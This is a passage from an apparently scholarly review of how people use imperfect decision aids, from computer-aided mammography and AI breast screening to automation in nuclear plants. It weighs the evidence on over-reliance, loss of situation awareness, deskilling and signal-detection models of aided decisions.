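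The procedure also favours the weighting explanation. Readers were told to examine the films in the normal way before consulting the prompts, which were on a separate printout. Those who did so had finished searching before they learned which areas had no prompts. They could still have searched less carefully because they expected the software to catch mistakes, and nobody recorded where they looked. Alberdi and colleagues considered both mechanisms and could not decide between them.

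If readers did give too much weight to the absence of prompts, their earlier experience gave them some reason to. In each set of 60 cases they had seen in Taylor and colleagues' trial, the software left one or two cancers and six to eleven healthy cases without prompts. At most a quarter of the cases without prompts had cancer, compared with a third in the new set. The researchers had disguised the change, and some readers didn't notice it. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought the prompts were more useful than before. In routine screening, where far fewer women have cancer, the absence of prompts is even more reassuring. Alberdi and colleagues' experiment therefore shows what can happen when software fails more often than its users expect, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

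Patient Care, a magazine for clinicians, reports another study with a similar but smaller effect. Of the cancers the software marked, doctors detected 82.7% without its help and 83.1% with it. Of those it missed, they detected 37.4% without its help and 30.1% with it. The cancers the software missed were therefore also much harder for doctors to find unaided. Prompts can't add much when they mark cancers doctors would have found anyway, but the absence of a prompt can discourage doctors from recalling patients whose cancers they are already likely to miss.

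### Stronger and weaker readers

Taylor and colleagues' trial may have found no average effect because gains for some readers cancelled out losses for others. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) tested this by reanalysing the trial's data. Every reader had judged every case both with and without prompts, so the reanalysis could compare the same people on the same mammograms, which Alberdi and colleagues' experiment could not do.

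Povyakalo and colleagues rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who had missed it without the software. They rated each reader's ability by the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, also without the software. A reader who recalled everybody would score 0 and a perfect reader would score 1. The readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how the software changed the probability of a correct recall for each combination of difficulty and ability.

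The model suggested dividing the readers at a score of 0.65 and the cancers at the point where half of the readers missed them. Two effects stood out:

- The 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers with the software, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 2.8.
- The six strongest readers recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers with the software, with an interval from 3.4 to 25.7.

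Without the software, the strongest readers had recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and the weaker readers 29%. The software removed that advantage, which fits the weighting explanation quite well. It correctly marked only 27% of the difficult cancers, so the absence of a mark was weak evidence that a case was clear, and the strongest readers could lose the most detections by relying on it. Weaker readers had fewer detections to lose on those cases and could gain some on the easier ones, where the software marked 82%.

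But the result for the strongest readers is fragile. It is based on six people and 89 decisions without the software, so a loss of 14.5 percentage points is about 13 decisions. The researchers chose the dividing line after seeing the results and describe the analysis as exploratory. Selecting the best six of 50 readers also selects people who were lucky in that session, and their luck would not carry over to the session with prompts. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this had little influence, because readers' ability scores were not significantly correlated with their hit rates. But the correlation was close to significance, so luck may still have mattered. Selecting difficult cancers should have had the opposite effect, since cancers that many people miss in one session tend to look easier in the next.

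The analysis also did not confirm the most obvious explanation, that missing prompts misled the strongest readers. If they had, the harm should have been concentrated among cancers that the software failed to mark. Povyakalo and colleagues checked the marked and unmarked cancers separately and found no statistically significant effect for these readers in either group, but with so few readers, the groups may have been too small to show one. The data provide stronger evidence that the same software can help one reader and hinder another than they do for any explanation of why.

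An average effect near zero therefore does not prove that an aid is harmless. In the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe the problem as balancing gains for some patients against harm to others. A hospital with unusually skilled readers may also get a different result from the hospitals in a trial.

### The older software in American clinics

In test sets, half or a third of the cases may contain cancer. Two large American studies examined CAD in ordinary screening, where the share is well under 1%. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) followed 43 facilities, seven of which adopted the software during the study. At those seven, the false-alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8% and biopsies increased by about a fifth. The hit rate rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase was not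 statistically significant.

These two pairs of rates correspond to a d' of about 2.15 before and 2.13 after, so readers seem mainly to have become more willing to recall women. But Fenton and colleagues, using readers' graded ratings, found a significant loss of accuracy. Either way, the criterion moved in the opposite direction from the one in Alberdi and colleagues' experiment. Prompts can make readers recall more people and their absence can make readers recall fewer, so the overall effect depends on how often each occurs and how seriously readers take it. The extra work from false prompts was also much more visible here than in the laboratory, as recalls and biopsies of healthy women.

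*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists read with detection software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in both groups. But among the 107 radiologists who had worked both ways, the hit rate was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it.

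That comparison within the same radiologists makes differences in skill an unlikely explanation, but the study did not assign mammograms to the two conditions at random, so the women, equipment or clinics could have differed. It also could not show whether radiologists had overlooked the extra missed cancers or had seen and dismissed them. It did show that American clinics had widely adopted the software without a measurable benefit for the women they screened.

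### AI-supported screening

Current systems learn to recognise cancer from large collections of mammograms and are much more accurate than the older software. Screening programmes also use them differently. As well as marking areas, an AI system may rate the whole mammogram and help determine how many people read it. This changes the workflow, which can change detection even if each reader searches exactly as before.

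An experiment with baggage scans shows the extreme case. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), 18 students looked for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of luggage. In one condition, the system hid every bag it judged safe, so participants checked only the rest. A system that was right 70% of the time would hide nine of every 30 forbidden items, and a 90% system would hide three. Participants could not find these items, however carefully they looked. Those using the 70% system were reluctant to accept this arrangement, while those using the 90% system rated it highly.

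In other conditions, participants saw every image along with the system's judgement. The 90% system had a d' of 2.56 by itself. Participants using it reached about 2.8 with a plain "danger" or "safe" message, but only 1.87 with two extra messages for uncertain cases. So the wording of the advice can determine whether a user does better or worse than the aid alone. But only six people used the 90% system, and Zhou did not test anyone without an aid, so the result does not show that these participants detected less than they would have unaided.

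The strongest evidence about AI in breast screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI system rated each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the others. The radiologists could see the score, and the system marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk mammograms.

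*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reported that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. The number of readings fell by 44%. Recalls rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.1% of women.

Finding more cancers at screening does not by itself show that fewer were missed, so the trial also followed the women for two years. It counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to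 chance, but the results showed that AI support was not worse by more than the margin the trial allowed. The hit rate was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and both groups had a false-alarm rate of 1.5%.

MASAI is good evidence that AI-supported screening today does not share the failures of the older software, but it does not show which part of the arrangement was responsible for the improvement. Readers had a more accurate aid, knew each woman's risk score and could give more time to the cases that needed it. They might still have searched low-scoring mammograms less carefully and missed a few cancers there, even if the system helped them find more cancers overall. The trial compared whole workflows, so its averages could hide such a loss, as Taylor and colleagues' averages may have done.

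*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed about 461,800 women in Germany. One function of the AI system, the "safety net", alerted readers if they had judged a mammogram normal but the system had classified it as highly suspicious. Because the alert comes after the first search, it can't distract readers from other areas during that search, although readers who expect it may search less carefully. The safety net led to the diagnosis of about 200 cancers. Readers found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.7 without it, but they chose when to use it, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

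Researchers have to record where radiologists look to find out whether AI narrows their search. Gommers and colleagues (2025) did this in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography*, with 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI support, the radiologists' eyes rested on 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent longer looking at the areas that contained cancer. They also became better at distinguishing cancer from healthy tissue. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a reader rates a random cancer case higher than a random healthy one, rose from 0.93 to 0.97.

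So readers with an accurate aid searched less but detected more. Searching less of the image is harmful only if the neglected part contains something the aid missed, which is rare with a good aid. When the AI does miss a cancer, the narrower search could still make readers more likely to miss it too, as the arrows did with the nuclear device. A set of 150 mammograms contains far too few of those cancers to measure this loss.

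## Does relying on an aid erode awareness and skill over time?

In the eye-tracking study, radiologists with AI support looked at less of each mammogram and still detected more cancer. But over months or years, a reliable aid might erode operators' awareness and skill. They may lose track of what is going on because they look less, and become worse at the task because they practise less. Someone who has lost track of a power plant can catch up by studying the instruments, but someone who has lost the skill may study them and still not know what is wrong. Either loss may go unnoticed until the aid fails or is no longer there.

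### The out-of-the-loop problem

An operator is "out of the loop" when automation does so much of a task that the person mostly supervises. The out-of-the-loop performance problem is the difficulty such operators have in taking over when the automation fails. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, attribute it to a possible loss of skills and of awareness. They give three reasons why awareness might fall:

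- Operators watch less carefully, because watching is tedious and the automation has earned their trust.
- They process information passively. To choose a course of action, they would have to relate the readings to one another, but to approve somebody else's choice they only have to find it plausible.
- The automation changes the feedback they get. A pilot flying by hand feels the aircraft becoming harder to hold level, while an autopilot may correct for it without the pilot noticing.

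When the automation fails, these operators have to notice the failure and work out the state of the system before they can respond, so even a correct response may come late.

Endsley and Kiris tested whether automation reduces awareness, using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend decisions. Participants worked at one of five levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, and had to continue after the system failed. Those with lower awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Participants stayed more aware at intermediate levels, where they still had some part in the decision, than under full automation.

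The participants' answers to questions about the situation suggest why. Those with full automation understood less of what the information meant, although they could report the basic facts about as well as the others. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. Participants had no second task, so competing work can't explain the loss. But the link between awareness and recovery is a correlation, and a brief session with an unfamiliar system is a poor guide to the effects of working in the same control room for years.

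### The trade-off across 18 experiments

A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Automation has a higher degree when it covers later stages of the work or does more within a stage. In a hospital, the four stages might be calling attention to abnormal symptoms, combining them into a diagnosis, recommending a treatment and delivering that treatment through a pump. The fourth stage goes beyond a decision aid, because the machine acts by itself.

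In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call the expected pattern the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but make things worse when it fails.

For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by outcome, counting statistically insignificant differences as ties. They then calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if more automation always goes with a higher outcome and −1 if it always goes with a lower one.

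| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Performance on other tasks while it works | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

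The benefit in routine work is clear, but the costs are less certain because they rest on one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values and leave routine performance as the only significant result. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change reliably in four and rose in two.

The awareness figure also mixes two kinds of evidence. Some experimenters asked participants what they knew about the situation. Others recorded errors, such as following wrong advice or missing a problem that the automation had failed to report, and the meta-analysts counted these errors as signs of poor awareness. But a well-informed operator can follow wrong advice by giving it too much weight, so part of the apparent loss of awareness might be the weighting error that Meyer and Kuchar describe.

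The most influential result concerns the step from aids that analyse information to aids that choose actions. In the six experiments that compared aids on either side of this step, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. The researchers suggest that people who choose their own actions stay better informed, much as people remember an answer better if they produced it themselves. They therefore advise designers to keep operators involved in choosing actions wherever a breakdown would be serious.

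The explanation is plausible, but only two of the six experiments reported performance after a breakdown. Three measured awareness, and two of those found no reliable change. An earlier experiment by Endsley and Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), even found higher awareness and lower workload when the automation chose among the options, although participants recovered worse from failures if it had been carrying out the actions. Letting automation choose actions may well be risky, but these data do not establish that lost awareness is the reason.

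### Licensed operators in realistic simulators

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubt that such results apply to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they question whether the existing data are suitable for decisions about complex workplaces.

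Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four experiments in nuclear plant simulators. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators stood by to help if something failed. The researchers searched performance data, awareness scores, video and interviews for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop. Experts examined the 17 probable cases, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. But the experiment did not vary the level of automation, so it could not show whether operators would have done better with less.

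Another reanalysis raised doubts about the concept of degree of automation. Three specialists had classified six realistic scenarios from 1998 as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done, such as how often controllers acted and for how long. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification. Degrees of automation are fairly easy to compare when an experimenter builds several versions of one aid, but much harder to compare in a plant where hundreds of automatic functions start and stop as conditions change.

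The main evidence against the trade-off is an experiment reported in full in Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews carried out test procedures on a simulated plant's pressure relief system, in which a valve could fail to close. They worked either manually or with a computerised procedure system at one of three levels of automation. Awareness rose with more automation, and crews handled failures about equally well in all conditions. The expected reduction in workload did not occur.

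Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the effect. Their most serious objection is that the plant failed while the aid kept working. An aid that helps people manage faults should not make them worse at it unless the aid itself breaks down or gives wrong advice. The experiment shows something about how well crews cope with plant faults with a working aid, but little about how they cope without one.

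They also objected to the measure of awareness, a questionnaire that operators answered after each scenario about which plant measurements had been important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The answers may also reflect general knowledge of the plant, which a licensed operator has before the scenario begins. Jamieson and Skraaning had defended the questionnaire in 2018 by pointing out that its scores changed when the scenarios changed. This shows that it measures more than general knowledge, but not that operators knew the current readings.

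The experiment might also have missed a real difference in how crews handled failures, since it had eight crews in each ordering of the conditions. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and handling failures. The operators themselves, however, reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the operators' performance had not suffered. That is reasonable if the ratings serve only to predict errors, but operators may notice that they are losing awareness before it affects their performance.

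In their response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion. They later proposed a broader definition of automation failure, which includes automation that works as designed but receives false readings from a faulty sensor. This blurs the objection's distinction between a failed plant and a failed aid. However, an aid with a faulty sensor misleads its operator, and the procedure system in their experiment did not.

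The awareness results on both sides are fragile, because the crews' improvement had a p-value of 0.05 in the 2018 presentation and the decline in the meta-analysis had a one-tailed p-value of 0.049. Professionals may also keep track of a system in ways that students can't, because they know which readings to check and when the automation tends to fail. Other work in realistic settings is also favourable to automation. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that perceived workload in a complex control task fell as automation increased, during both disruptions and normal operation. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation.

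### Wrong advice and missing advice

An aid can fail by giving no recommendation or by giving a wrong one. Without a recommendation, operators may at least realize that they have to work the problem out themselves, whereas a wrong one gives them an answer and so a reason to stop looking.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared the effects of losing an aid's advice and receiving wrong advice. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process control system. Two groups had an aid that gave perfect advice on several trials, then failed without warning. The advice disappeared for one group and was wrong for the other. A third group had no aid. Correct advice made diagnosis faster and more accurate. Participants were slower and somewhat less accurate when the advice disappeared, but their accuracy fell much further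 when it was wrong.

The slower diagnoses are what we would expect if people had not been following the situation and had to catch up. The wrong diagnoses could come from either checking less or giving the aid too much weight, as could the cancers missed when the software gave no prompt. Accuracy and speed alone can't distinguish these causes, so the larger harm from wrong advice doesn't necessarily mean that people lost more awareness.

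The same problem affects an experiment with an aid that directs attention. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (*Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, 2023) asked 126 people to find the one hostile ship among six on a screen. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by moving closer or shadowed it by copying its movements. Participants moved their ship up to 35 times, watched how the others responded and then identified the hostile ship and its behaviour. About a quarter of the other ships' moves were random, so a few moves were rarely enough to tell.

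From the sixth move, the aid highlighted the ship whose movements best fitted one of the hostile patterns. The aid was right on 87% of trials. Participants using it were right on 75%, which Patton and colleagues report as an improvement of roughly 25%. They also needed about 16 moves instead of 20. As in the experiments with coloured dots, participants did better with the aid than alone, but worse than if they had always followed it.

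When the aid highlighted the wrong ship, participants agreed with it 71% of the time. Patton and colleagues note that this is below the aid's 87% reliability, so participants were not simply following it. Participants also agreed with the aid on 87% of all trials, so the averages imply roughly the following for every 100 trials.

| | Participant agreed | Participant disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (87 trials) | 78 | 9 |
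| Aid wrong (13 trials) | 9 | 4 |

Participants therefore rejected good advice about as often as they accepted bad advice. The 71% also doesn't show how many errors the aid caused. The aid chose the wrong ship when that ship's movements looked hostile, and the same movements could have misled an unaided person. To measure how many errors the aid caused, the researchers would have needed people without the aid to judge the same sequences.

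Agreement with a wrong suggestion doesn't measure awareness either, because a participant who followed all six ships and found the highlighted one most suspicious would give the same answer as one who watched only the highlighted ship. Patton and colleagues did not ask participants where the other ships were or how they had been moving, which is the knowledge an attention aid seems most likely to reduce.

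### Loss of skill

Patton and colleagues also tested participants after removing the aid. Participants completed eight trials without it, 16 with it, and then two more that they knew would be without it. They did significantly worse on the last two trials than on the first eight, even though the aid had reduced the burden on memory and could have freed them to learn the hostile patterns. Accuracy on the last two was 39% for participants who had seen only the highlighting and 50% for those who had also seen an explanation of it, but the difference was not significant.

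This result may not mean that participants lost skill within 45 minutes. They made only about 17 moves on each of the last two trials, compared with an average of 20 across all unaided trials, and people who made more moves tended to be more accurate. They may have kept the habit of stopping early, which had worked well with the aid, without getting any worse at recognising a hostile ship. Two trials per person are also too few to show whether they would have recovered. The experiment does show that people did not learn to manage without a good aid by using it for 16 trials.

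The most prominent evidence about experts is a Polish study of colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspected ones on the live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the system was introduced, they used it in some examinations but not others, so the researchers could compare their unaided work before and after.

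| Three-month period | AI in use during the examination | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If the AI caused it, doctors who use such systems could miss adenomas when the system is unavailable.

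However, the study was observational and had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same months, so other changes during that time could have lowered the detection rate. The number of examinations rose by 74%, from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may examine each patient less thoroughly. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. The detection rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor found an adenoma, so it would also fall if fewer patients had one.

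The examinations with AI add to these doubts. Their detection rate was also lower than the unaided rate before AI was introduced, although randomised trials have generally found that such systems help doctors find more adenomas. A heavier workload or a change in patients would explain both lower rates, as would a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. The study can't rule out either explanation.

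Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They might instead have become used to waiting for the AI to mark something and searched less actively when it was off. That would be a change in attention, like the habit of stopping early in the ship task. A doctor who knew about it might correct it quickly, whereas a loss of skill would probably need retraining. Both could produce the same detection rate, so the study is a good reason to monitor unaided performance but weak evidence that doctors had lost the ability to recognise adenomas.

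### When an aid maintains awareness and when it replaces it

Operators can lose awareness when they can do their job for long periods without it. An anaesthetist who hears the oximeter's tone still has to decide whether a falling pitch matters, which keeps the patient's condition in mind. An operator who only confirms an aid's recommendations can be right for long periods without knowing why. This difference would explain why Endsley and Kiris's participants understood more when they shared in the decisions, and it is consistent with status displays working better than command displays when the aid is wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning's results are also compatible with this explanation, because a procedure system that takes over routine steps could give the crew more time to follow the plant, provided they still have to follow it.

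Adding explanations to an aid keeps all of its automation, but it did not make people more accurate in an experiment by Patton and colleagues. In a lecture for a NASA academy, the speaker argued that transparency, or showing operators what the automation is doing and why, supports awareness and can reduce the harm when automation fails. The experiment tested one form of transparency by showing half of the participants a sentence with each suggestion, for example that a ship had been shadowing theirs for 13 of the last 15 moves. These participants paused to read the sentence when it first appeared, and they trusted the aid more than the others did. They agreed with wrong suggestions 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading a reason is still passive, and it takes attention that people could have spent watching the ships.

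Some loss of awareness may be a price worth paying. Suppose automation gains an amount *g* in each routine case and costs an amount *c* in each case where it fails, compared with working without it. If *p* is the share of cases in which it fails, it is worth having on average when

$$p < \frac{g}{g+c}$$

If a failure does nine times as much harm as a routine case does good, an aid has to fail in fewer than one case in ten to do more good than harm. But the harm per failure is unlikely to stay the same as the aid improves. Operators who see fewer failures have less reason to check and less practice at taking over, so each remaining failure may do more harm. A designer who makes an aid ten times as reliable should therefore expect the total harm from its failures to fall less than tenfold.

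## Is awareness a separate benefit or detection under another name?

Many of the gains and losses of awareness described so far involve operators who looked more closely, looked in fewer places or stopped looking. A detection theorist can accept these findings and still deny that awareness is a separate benefit, because someone who looks more closely gets better evidence, and in signal detection theory better evidence means a higher d'.

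These effects seem to lie outside the theory only because Meyer and Kuchar assume, for simplicity, that an alert does not change the operator's own evidence. Without that assumption, an aid can affect a decision both by supplying its own evidence and by making the operator's evidence better or worse.

### When an alert changes the operator's own d'

A detector's ROC curve plots its hit rate against its false-alarm rate as its criterion changes, and a detector with a higher d' has a higher curve. An operator who responds to an alert only by requiring less evidence moves along the same curve, but one who also starts to look more carefully moves to a higher curve.

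In 1995, Papastavrou and Lehto modelled a person and a warning as two decision-makers and ran an experiment to check the model. Meyer and Kuchar report that the two together did better than either alone, and that the data suggested people may work on different curves with and without an alert. One possible reason is that people pay more attention after an alert, and so collect and interpret their observations more carefully.

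Research on vision makes this plausible. People detect a faint signal faster when a cue shows them where to look. This could be because attention improves the evidence or because people become more willing to say yes about the cued place. *Visual Attention Modulates Signal Detectability* (Hawkins, Hillyard and colleagues, 1990) found that cueing raised d', which measures sensitivity separately from willingness to say yes.

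However, two curves do not prove that attention changed. Alarms tend to go off for the more obvious signals, which an operator would detect more easily even with the alarm disconnected, as doctors did in the study that Patient Care reported. To show a change in attention, an experimenter has to compare the same cases with and without the aid.

Other work on the same model does not settle whether awareness is a separate benefit. In *A Distributed Signal Detection Theory Model*, Lehto and Papastavrou (1991) compared a warning that is always present on a product with one that appears selectively, and concluded that selectivity always makes warnings more effective. This makes sense if warnings work only as information, because a permanent warning doesn't distinguish dangerous cases from safe ones. But a permanent warning might still help by making a careless user look, which is the effect in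 dispute. In *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds*, Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues later paid drivers in a simulator to make safe decisions about overtaking. They studied the quality of the drivers' decisions and not their perception, so the experiment wasn't designed to show whether a warning helps drivers see better.

Invented figures can illustrate how much a change in attention could matter. Suppose an operator has a d' of 1.5 and an aid has a d' of 1. By Meyer and Kuchar's formula, they can reach a combined d' of about 1.67 if the operator attends as closely as before. If having the aid makes the operator attend less, so that the operator's own d' falls to 1, the best combined value is about 1.30, which is worse than having no aid, even though the operator weights the aid perfectly. This aid does harm if it lowers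 the operator's own d' below about 1.28, a drop of about 15%.

The total change has two parts. If D is the best combined sensitivity, d<sub>H</sub> the operator's d' without the aid, d<sub>H</sub>* the operator's own d' when using it, and d<sub>A</sub> the aid's d', then

$$D(d_H^*, d_A) - d_H = \underbrace{[D(d_H, d_A) - d_H]}_{\text{the aid's information}} + \underbrace{[D(d_H^*, d_A) - D(d_H, d_A)]}_{\text{the change in the operator}}$$

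In the illustration, the aid's information adds 0.17 and the operator's reduced attention takes away 0.37, a net loss of 0.20.

The operator's d' may also rise after an alert and fall after silence. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 cases, half of them with a signal. It assumes that the aid is not biased toward yes or no, that misses and false alarms are equally bad, and that the operator weights the aid correctly. The combined d' with unchanged attention is 1.71 here, not 1.67, because the table uses the full calculation instead of the formula.

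| Operator's own d' | Combined d' | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, with no aid | 1.50 | 113 | 113 |
| 1.5 after an alert and after silence | 1.71 | 98 | 98 |
| 1.0 after an alert and after silence | 1.30 | 129 | 129 |
| 2.0 after an alert, 1.0 after silence | 1.72 | 123 | 76 |

The operator in the last row has the highest combined d' but misses more signals than with no aid. The aid is silent for 96 of the 123 missed signals. An evaluator who calculated only the combined d' would conclude that the change in attention did no harm.

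The extended model also covers uninformative aids. If meaningless tones raised an operator's d' from 1.5 to 1.7, they would help about as much as the informative aid in the second row. The model can also describe the effect of the arrows that seem to have made people miss the nuclear device, as a fall in d' for anything the arrows did not point to. A detection theorist can explain both effects without a separate concept of awareness.

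But the model can fit almost any result if a change in d' is the only evidence that attention changed. Testing it requires an independent measure of attention, such as a record of where people look, and even that can mislead. In the eye-tracking study of mammography, an analyst who took a smaller search area to mean a lower d' would have predicted the opposite of what happened.

### What happens outside the aided decision

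Someone who sees awareness as a separate benefit can accept the extended model but argue that it covers only the decision the aid was built to support. Operators also have to anticipate events, choose what to do, perform other tasks and take over when the aid fails.

Anticipation is awkward to score as detection because it can remove the signal. Suppose an air traffic controller notices that two aircraft will come too close in ten minutes and turns one of them. The conflict never happens, so the controller scores no hit, and if the aid had already given an alert, that alert looks like a false alarm. An evaluator could define the signal as a conflict that would have occurred if nobody had acted, but would then have to judge which conflicts those were.

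Detecting a problem also doesn't determine the response to it. Two anaesthetists may notice a fall in oxygen saturation equally reliably, but only one may realise that the breathing circuit has disconnected. Measures of detection in one task, such as d', don't include benefits to other tasks. When Wickens and Colcombe lowered the threshold of a traffic alert, part of the benefit was better control of a cursor, a separate task from detecting conflicts.

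Recovery from failure is the hardest of the four to fit into the model. Two aids could give the same combined d' for years while one left its operators knowing much less about what the rest of the plant was doing, and the difference would matter only when an aid failed.

A detection theorist can answer that each of these abilities breaks down into further questions with their own signals and noise, such as whether a valve is open or whether a tank will overflow within five minutes. This answer is good, but it concedes much of the awareness theorist's point. Awareness would then be the ability to answer many questions, most of which nobody has asked yet, and d' for the one question the aid addresses would not measure it. On this reading, awareness is the same kind of thing as detection but still a separate benefit of an aid, because an operator could gain it without getting better at the aided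 decision.

### Measuring awareness apart from performance

This argument matters in practice only if researchers can measure operators' awareness without inferring it from their performance. The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the displays, asks questions about the situation, and then resumes the simulation. The operator's score depends on how well the answers match the true state of the simulation when it was frozen.

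In a simulated operation, the experimenter might ask an anaesthetist what the patient's oxygen saturation is, why it is falling and what it will be in two minutes. These questions correspond to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The score depends on the answers, not on what the anaesthetist does next. An anaesthetist can answer every question correctly and then choose the wrong treatment, or answer badly and still respond in time because an alarm sounds.

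SAGAT has several limits:

- With the displays blank, operators have to answer from memory. A skilled operator may not memorise a reading that takes a second to look up.
- The pauses interrupt the task, and the questions may teach operators what to pay attention to.
- It needs a simulator, since nobody can freeze a real operation.
- The experimenter chooses the questions. An aid will seem to improve awareness if most of them concern information that the aid displays.

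The last limit matters most for comparing awareness with detection. If the aid warns of low saturation and the experimenter asks whether saturation is low, the awareness score measures detection again. To find a separate benefit, the experimenter has to ask about things the aid does not report.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) doesn't require operators to answer from memory. The experimenter asks questions while the operator works with the displays visible, and times the answers. An operator who knows where to find a reading answers quickly and counts as aware. A delay before accepting a question can also indicate high workload. SPAM and tests that rely on memory may disagree about the same aid, because a well-organised display could make information easier to find without helping operators remember more of it.

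Other measures are less useful for separating awareness from performance. The Global Implicit Measure, a technique for pilots, compares what they do from moment to moment with what they should be doing to achieve their goals. A pilot may score poorly because they didn't notice a problem, or because they noticed it but couldn't respond. Since the score is itself a measure of performance, it can't be used to show that awareness improves performance.

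Asking operators how aware they feel avoids that problem, but it relies on them knowing what they have missed. *Feedback and driver situation awareness (SA)* (2008) compared drivers' ratings of their own awareness with their answers to questions about the situation and their running commentary. The answers and commentary showed an effect of feedback on awareness, but the ratings did not agree with them, and drivers seemed not to notice when their awareness fell short. An operator's statement that an aid keeps them informed is therefore weak evidence that it does.

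*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, identified 38 tools and grouped them into self-ratings, ratings by observers, questions to the operator and physiological measures. For most of the tools, there was limited evidence that they measure what they are supposed to. SAGAT had the most support, and the review suggests it as current best practice despite concerns about its ease of use.

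Researchers also disagree about whose awareness to measure. Stanton, Salmon and Walker sort the main models into those that place awareness in an individual, in a team or in a whole system of people and equipment. The nuclear operator who used an alarm to keep track of a filling tank might not know the current level if an experimenter froze the plant and asked for it. The operator would then score poorly as an individual, although the operator and the alarm together were keeping track of the tank. But the operator's own knowledge would matter again if the alarm failed, so neither individual nor system scoring is right for every purpose.

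### Is awareness a circular explanation?

Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, distinguishes between using the term "situation awareness" to describe a phenomenon and using it to name a cause. He thinks the description is valuable because it draws attention to how people and their surroundings together determine what matters. But he warns that treating awareness as a cause can be circular. If an investigator says that an anaesthetist missed a falling pulse because of lost awareness, and the only evidence of lost awareness is the miss itself, the explanation adds nothing to the description of the error.

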